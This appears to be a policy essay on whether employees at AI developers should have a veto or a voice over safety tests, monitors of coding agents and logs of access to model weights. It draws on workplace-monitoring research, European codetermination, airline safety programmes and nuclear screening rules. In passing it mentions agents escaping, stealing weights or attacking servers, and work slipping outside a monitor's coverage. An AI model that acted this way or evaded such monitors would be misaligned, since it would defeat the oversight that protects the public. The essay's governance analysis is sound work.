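Employees' veto should not cover whether a monitor exists, because an unwatched agent can harm outsiders just as an untested model can. Even a veto over the terms alone could make the monitor useless. If employees insisted on deleting every session after an hour, investigators would have nothing to read. A neutral arbiter, like the chair of a German conciliation board, would therefore need the power to settle disputes and reject terms that stopped the monitor from working. The company could run the monitor during talks, provided it did not use the results to discipline anyone. This would prevent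 employees from delaying protection while still giving management a reason to reach an agreement.

Some evaluations also monitor staff. For example, a developer might measure how much a model speeds up AI research by timing its own researchers with and without it. Management should be free to order this test without their agreement, because it could show that the model is dangerous. But the test also records how fast each person works, so the researchers could fairly demand a binding promise that nobody will use those records to set their pay.

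### When staff want a test and leadership refuses

A veto would help employees who think that the company is testing too little only if management wanted to drop an existing test. Belfield treats AI workers as "veto players", a term from political science for people whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Employees with that power still couldn't make the company introduce a new test.

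Employees can be denied a veto over tests on the ground that they do not represent the public, and still be allowed to demand tests on the public's behalf. This can be consistent because a missing test could lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas an unnecessary one usually only wastes time and money. Employees who ask for a delay also often risk lowering the value of their own shares, which makes them more believable, though they may still be wrong.

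Two arguments weigh against letting employees order a test directly. More testing is not always safer, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a team could demand tests to delay a rival team's product. It would be better to let employees refer the question to someone independent. For example, a request from 20 evaluators could require the board's safety committee to decide on a proposed test within a week, and the company could not release the model until the committee decided.

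Without a procedure like this, staff have to start a new campaign each time they object to a project. Belfield quotes two anonymous Google employees who wrote, during a 2018 protest against a censored search engine for China, that employees organising against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

### Employees' approval and the public's

An approved test or monitor can be legitimate to employees but not to the public. Suchman's review of research on organisations, *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Something has pragmatic legitimacy when it serves people's own interests, moral legitimacy when they judge it to be right, and cognitive legitimacy when they find it understandable or take it for granted. Employees might accept measure C because it protects their shares, because they think criminals should not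 get the weights, or because they have worked at banks where every system kept such a log.

Employees' agreement does not show outsiders whether the company's models are safe. A workforce could approve a testing programme that the public would consider far too limited. The public might also welcome a monitor that searched engineers' messages for signs of disloyalty, since its own messages would not be searched.

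*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that when unions negotiate over AI at work, they "act as representatives of the people". That is plausible if the people are the union's members and the AI is in their own workplace, but much less plausible if the model could help someone attack a hospital on another continent. The patients there did not elect the developer's union, the developer's shareholders, Anthropic's trustees or the members of OpenAI's safety committee. Trustees without shares may be more impartial than employees with them, but that does not make the trustees anyone's representatives.

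Elected legislatures have a better claim than a company's executives or staff to represent the people a model could harm, although each legislature represents only its own citizens and the harm can spread far beyond them. Legislatures can require minimum testing that neither a chief executive nor a staff vote can waive, as the European Union has done. An engineer in Munich could fully support that requirement and still object to someone in California monitoring her messages.

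## Studies and other industries: what consultation changes

No known study compares AI developers that consulted their staff about a monitor with those that did not. The research comes from other workplaces, and most of it is about whether monitoring makes people work better or whether employee representatives change how a company performs. Airlines and nuclear plants are a closer comparison in one respect, because they monitor skilled staff to prevent disasters.

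### What monitoring does to workers

Employers usually monitor people to improve their performance, but *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that electronic monitoring does so on average. The study combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. Monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took. Workers' attitudes depended more on how the monitoring was done, and were better where it was more open and less invasive.

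Another meta-analysis from the same year, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), reached similar results. Across 70 samples, it found a correlation of -0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is effectively zero. The correlation was 0.11 with stress, -0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as working slowly on purpose or wasting the company's resources. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between people.

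The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the experiments were also very unlike ordinary work. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Much of the research in real workplaces was done in call centres, where a company can easily count what each person does.

For measure B (the monitor on coding agents) and measure C (the log of access to model weights), the results on stress matter more than those on performance, because neither measure is meant to make engineers more productive. A monitor that catches one escaping agent a year could be well worth having even if it has no effect on engineers' output.

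### Whether having a say changes the reaction

*Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice* (Alge, 2001) describes an experiment that varied how an employer monitored temporary workers' computer tasks. The workers felt their privacy was less invaded, and thought the procedure fairer, when the monitoring covered only activities relevant to the job and when they had some input into it. A developer could apply the finding about relevance without consulting anyone, by limiting measure B to agent sessions and leaving out employees' chats with each other.

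In *The role of participation and control in the effects of computer monitoring*, Douthitt and Aiello (2001) studied having a voice separately from having control over monitoring. Participants did complex computer tasks in a laboratory. Some had a real chance to express their views, and others had little. Some were not monitored, some were monitored, and some could control the monitoring. Participants with more voice thought the process was fairer. Under monitoring, they were also more satisfied with the task than participants with little voice.

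But having a voice did not stop monitored people from doing worse on the complex tasks. Only control over the monitoring did, and even then the protection was clear only for those who had started out performing well. A developer can give engineers a voice in the design of measure B, but it can't safely let each of them turn it off, because the agent would then work unwatched too. The experiment suggests that consultation might make engineers resent the monitor less without removing the distraction of being watched.

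Management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment, according to their Harvard Business Review article, reposted by EQ Consultants (2022). Companies with badly behaved staff may monitor more, so the team also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, after telling half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more.

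Thiel's explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and shift the responsibility to whoever is watching. An engineer who thinks "the monitor will catch it" might similarly check an agent's work less carefully. This is a concern for measure B because the monitor can miss things the engineer would have noticed.

Fair treatment reduced the cheating, but in the experiment this meant that the administrator was respectful and paid the promised reward, not that people were asked about the monitoring. The researchers sensibly recommend giving employees a say in when surveillance is appropriate, but their experiment did not test this. They also mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. If that figure is roughly right, an employer could get much of the benefit by explaining the monitoring well, without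 a formal consultation.

The purpose of monitoring also matters. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies in which employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them. Monitoring can still deter a specific kind of misconduct if people expect to be caught and punished. Thiel's team accept earlier findings that it reduced theft by restaurant workers. Measure C looks more like that case, because copying model weights is a rare, serious and deliberate act. Measure B covers a large part of an engineer's working day, so the findings about resentment and lost responsibility are more relevant to it.

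### Natural experiments on employee representation

Laboratory studies last minutes or hours, but changes in the law let economists see what happens over years when real employees gain or lose representatives. The best example for consultation comes from Finland, because representatives there gained a voice but almost no formal power.

In 1991 Finland gave employees in firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation in company decisions. Employers and employees could negotiate the form, and most chose an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, the employees could claim 20% of the seats on a board or management group, and the firm chose which body. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared firms above and below the 150-worker line, before and after the law. Representatives they interviewed said that their role was to improve communication and that they had no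 direct power over decisions.

Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the firms the law covered, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 14%. Layoffs and other moves out of work fell by about 2 percentage points a year during a severe recession. Job satisfaction rose modestly. The number of people leaving for other jobs did not clearly change, which weakens the argument that a developer must consult its researchers or lose them.

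Harju and colleagues contrast this with field experiments in Indian clothing factories and Chinese manufacturing, where anonymous surveys made workers more satisfied and less likely to quit. Most Finnish firms already had shop-floor representatives before 1991, so the new law may have added little for dissatisfied workers. It is unclear whether an American AI developer is more like the Finnish firms or the factories. Like the factory workers, its engineers usually have no elected representative, but many of them can complain directly to a senior researcher and expect an answer.

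A German reform allows a similar test of seats on company boards. Until August 1994, every new German stock corporation had to reserve a third of its supervisory board for employees, however small it was. Those founded later with up to 500 employees had no employee directors, while older ones had to keep them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee directors made no measurable difference to wages. Companies that had them produced 2% to 8% more per worker and held more capital, so there was no sign that the rule had deterred investment.

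Tyler Cowen's objection to employee directors rested on an estimate that they reduced shareholder value by about 26%. The 1994 comparison can't test that figure directly because most of the companies had no publicly traded shares. But if giving employees a third of the board seats did similar damage to a business, some of it should have shown up in output or investment.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviewed the wider research and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. It suggests the effects are small partly because most codetermination laws give employees little authority, and partly because countries that pass them already have a lot of informal consultation. German works councils have stronger rights, and studies associate them with fewer departures and slightly higher pay. Those studies mostly compare workplaces that chose to elect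 a council with workplaces that didn't, so other differences between the workplaces could explain the results.

None of this research measured whether a dangerous product became safer, but it makes it hard to argue that an AI developer couldn't afford to consult its staff.

### Representatives and new technology

Workplaces in Europe with employee representatives seem more likely to monitor employees than those without, which suggests that representatives do not usually block monitoring. In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) analysed a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 countries. After allowing for size, industry, country and other differences, they found that workplaces with employee representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to use data analysis to monitor employees' performance.

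Their explanation is that representatives negotiate limits on how managers use the data. Staff then react less badly, which makes the technology more worthwhile for the employer. That would be encouraging for measure B, but the survey did not record what the representatives negotiated, so the explanation remains a theory.

Belloc and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of employee representation on monitoring by comparing workplaces within four employees of the legal size threshold above which employees can demand representation. Workplaces above the threshold were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 4.6 points more likely to monitor performance digitally. Taken literally, this would mean that every workplace that gained representatives because of the threshold also started monitoring, which is implausible. The result on monitoring also lost statistical significance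 when the comparison was limited to workplaces even closer to the threshold. It is safer to conclude that representatives don't generally prevent monitoring than that they cause it. Even that conclusion has exceptions, since an earlier German study found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology in most plants.

Another of their findings may be more relevant to researchers at an AI developer. In workplaces where many employees solve unfamiliar problems, monitoring was associated with fewer small improvements to how work was done than would otherwise be expected. Also having representatives seemed to offset this. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they found the pattern in only one of the kinds of innovation they examined. It fits the idea that people stop experimenting when they feel watched and start again once they trust the limits on monitoring.

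*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) surveyed 440 German companies with works councils in 2025 and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Only 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, and only 35% in planning it. The survey asked about technology in general, so not every case would have required the council's consent. Even so, about half of the councils reported a lack of involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing technology. In the researchers' view, such councils have to fight repeatedly even for rights that the law guarantees. A developer's Munich staff could have strong legal rights and still hear about measure B only after the head office had designed it.

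Employees seemed to accept AI more readily where the company had involved them or their council. But managers and council members supplied the ratings of acceptance, and companies on good terms with their staff may find it easier both to consult them and to win their support. The number of companies with a works agreement on AI rose from 4 in the 2024 survey to 31 a year later, so researchers may soon be able to compare the agreements themselves. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, states that the effect of employees' voice on how firms adopt AI is largely unstudied.

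### What surveys have asked AI experts

Jonas Schuett, who proposed internal audit for AI developers, led the 2023 survey *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. His team invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, and the 51 who replied rated 50 possible safety practices. Of these respondents, 98% agreed that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release and let outsiders audit them. The list also included background checks on key employees, a system for tracking copies of model weights, and a requirement that at least two people make critical decisions.

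That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because laws and safety frameworks have since adopted many of the practices. It shows that measure A, the compulsory test before release, had broad support among experts before any law required it. But the researchers selected those experts for their knowledge of the field, so the results don't represent developers' staff. None of the 50 practices was about consulting employees, and no known later survey has covered whether a developer's staff want a say in evaluations or monitoring.

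### How airlines agreed on monitoring with pilots

American airlines have monitored their pilots for decades under agreements with the pilots' unions. The law requires airliners to carry flight data recorders, so that investigators can find out what happened after a crash. Airlines can also analyse the data from ordinary flights to find mistakes before they cause an accident. That use is voluntary, and airlines needed the pilots' cooperation to make it work. The programme is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, and it typically works like this:

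1. Software checks each flight's data and flags events outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep.
2. A monitoring team, which normally includes pilots from the union, reviews the flagged events without seeing the crew's names.
3. If the team needs an explanation, a "gatekeeper" contacts the crew. The gatekeeper is normally a union representative and is the only person who can connect a flight with a name.
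4. After a set period, the airline removes the identifying details, so that nobody can make the connection any more.

Since 2001 a federal rule has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using data from approved programmes to punish pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The agreement between the airline and the union separately limits what the airline can do.

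Data can show that an approach was too fast, but not that the pilots had misunderstood an instruction. A second voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, encourages pilots to report their own mistakes, usually within 24 hours of finishing work. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA tries to agree whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA does not seek a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, and the airline can't use the report to discipline the pilot, though the committee can still require retraining. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

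A safety programme that requires agreement can lapse when the parties disagree. The reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 because the airline and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline. The airline lost a source of safety information until the two sides reached a new agreement. A developer could lose a monitor in the same way if keeping it depended on renewing an agreement with its staff.

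Nobody knows exactly how many accidents these programmes have prevented. American airlines became much safer over the same period, but they also gained better aircraft, training and warning systems. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence that such agreements can last than that they save lives.

#### Applying the airline rules to measure B

An AI developer could copy most of the flight-data procedure. The monitor would flag a session, and a safety researcher would read it with the engineer's name replaced by a number. If the researcher needed to ask why the engineer had given the agent a certain permission, a gatekeeper elected by employees would contact the engineer. The gatekeeper would reveal the name to management only if there was evidence of a deliberate act, such as helping an agent steal weights.

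Airlines can usually wait days or weeks to review a flight, while an escaping agent may do serious damage within hours. But a developer can halt the agent immediately without knowing who started the session, and ask the gatekeeper about the engineer afterwards.

Anonymity would be harder to maintain for engineers than for pilots. A flight recorder stores speeds and altitudes, whereas a transcript contains the engineer's own words and often the name of the project. In a team of five, the reviewer might recognise the author. The developer could have a model remove identifying details before a person reads the transcript, though it would probably miss some. A ban on using the records for discipline would therefore matter more than it does for flight data.

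Self-reporting could help too. An engineer who dismissed a genuine alert or gave an agent too much access might admit it if the company promised not to punish honest mistakes. The developer could make that promise for itself, but not for a regulator. The FAA sits on the committees and has agreed to limit its own enforcement, but no AI regulator is known to have made a comparable arrangement for developers' employees.

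### How nuclear plants impose screening by law

Nuclear plants use almost the opposite approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to screen people who work unescorted in protected areas. Operators must check each person's identity, employment history and criminal record and arrange a psychological assessment. Once the person has access, supervisors and colleagues must watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The rules apply to managers and contractors as well as maintenance staff.

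Operators must also run random drug and alcohol tests, with enough tests each year to equal half the number of people covered. If a laboratory finds a drug, a doctor first checks for a legitimate medical explanation, such as a prescription. If there isn't one, the person loses access for at least 14 days after a first violation and usually for at least five years after a second. The person can ask for a review.

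A union cannot negotiate these minimum rules away, and it is unlikely to narrow them in court. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected a union's attempt to exempt clerical, maintenance and warehouse workers at the Diablo Canyon plant in California from random testing. Employees and their unions can influence the rules by commenting when the NRC proposes them, but so can anyone else.

The union can still bargain over what the rules leave open. For example, an operator must remove someone's access after a positive test, but the union may negotiate over whether the company also dismisses the person or offers treatment. The union can also seek a right to independent arbitration. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit rejected the operator Exelon's argument that new NRC rules no longer allowed arbitrators to review its decisions to deny access, so employees with a right to arbitration could still use it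 to challenge a mistaken denial.

Measure C fits this model better than measure B. Stolen weights could endanger people who have no voice in the company, and relatively few employees need access to the weights. A legislature could require developers to log every access by name, suspend access after a serious alert, and apply both rules to executives. Employees would then negotiate the appeals process, pay during a suspension, and whether a false alarm stays on someone's record.

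No AI law is yet as specific as the NRC's rules. Developers mostly write their own requirements for staff monitoring, so an engineer can reasonably ask for more influence over those requirements than a nuclear worker has over federal law. An alert about "unusual" access to weights depends on a judgement about what is normal, while a drug test has a defined threshold and a doctor to check the result. The right to an independent review is therefore at least as important for AI staff as for nuclear workers.

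### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

The experiments and the airline agreements suggest that people care a great deal about the terms of monitoring. Participants objected less when monitoring was relevant to the job, and pilots accepted constant recording once their unions controlled access to names. The nuclear example shows that a safety measure can also operate for decades without anyone's agreement if the law requires it of every employer. A nuclear engineer who dislikes drug tests can't avoid them by moving to another American plant, whereas a researcher who dislikes measure B at one developer might find a job at another that doesn't use it.

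The studies disagree more about how much having a say matters. Laboratory participants who had a say reported clearly fairer treatment, while Finnish employees who gained representatives were only modestly more satisfied and no less likely to leave. The difference may arise because the experiments asked people about a particular monitor they had just experienced, whereas a seat on an advisory council has little to do with most employees' daily work. If so, a developer would gain more from asking engineers how long to keep their own transcripts than from setting up a general staff council.

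Differences in pay, bargaining power and beliefs about AI limit how far these results apply to an AI developer. Temporary workers and restaurant staff have little power to refuse a monitor. Pilots are more like AI researchers because they have strong unions and valuable skills, but they would die in a crash along with their passengers. An engineer whose agent attacks a distant company's servers doesn't face that kind of risk. However, many AI researchers already worry about losing control of their models, so they may accept a safety monitor more readily than call-centre workers accept software that counts their calls.

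None of the studies measured whether engineers who had no say in the monitoring move their work to tools the monitor doesn't cover, which is what a developer most needs to know about measure B. A developer could find out by consulting some teams before introducing the monitor, giving other teams only an explanation, and comparing how much agent work disappeared from monitored accounts in each group. Anthropic already calculates what share of employees' agent activity its monitor covers, so it has much of the data for this comparison.
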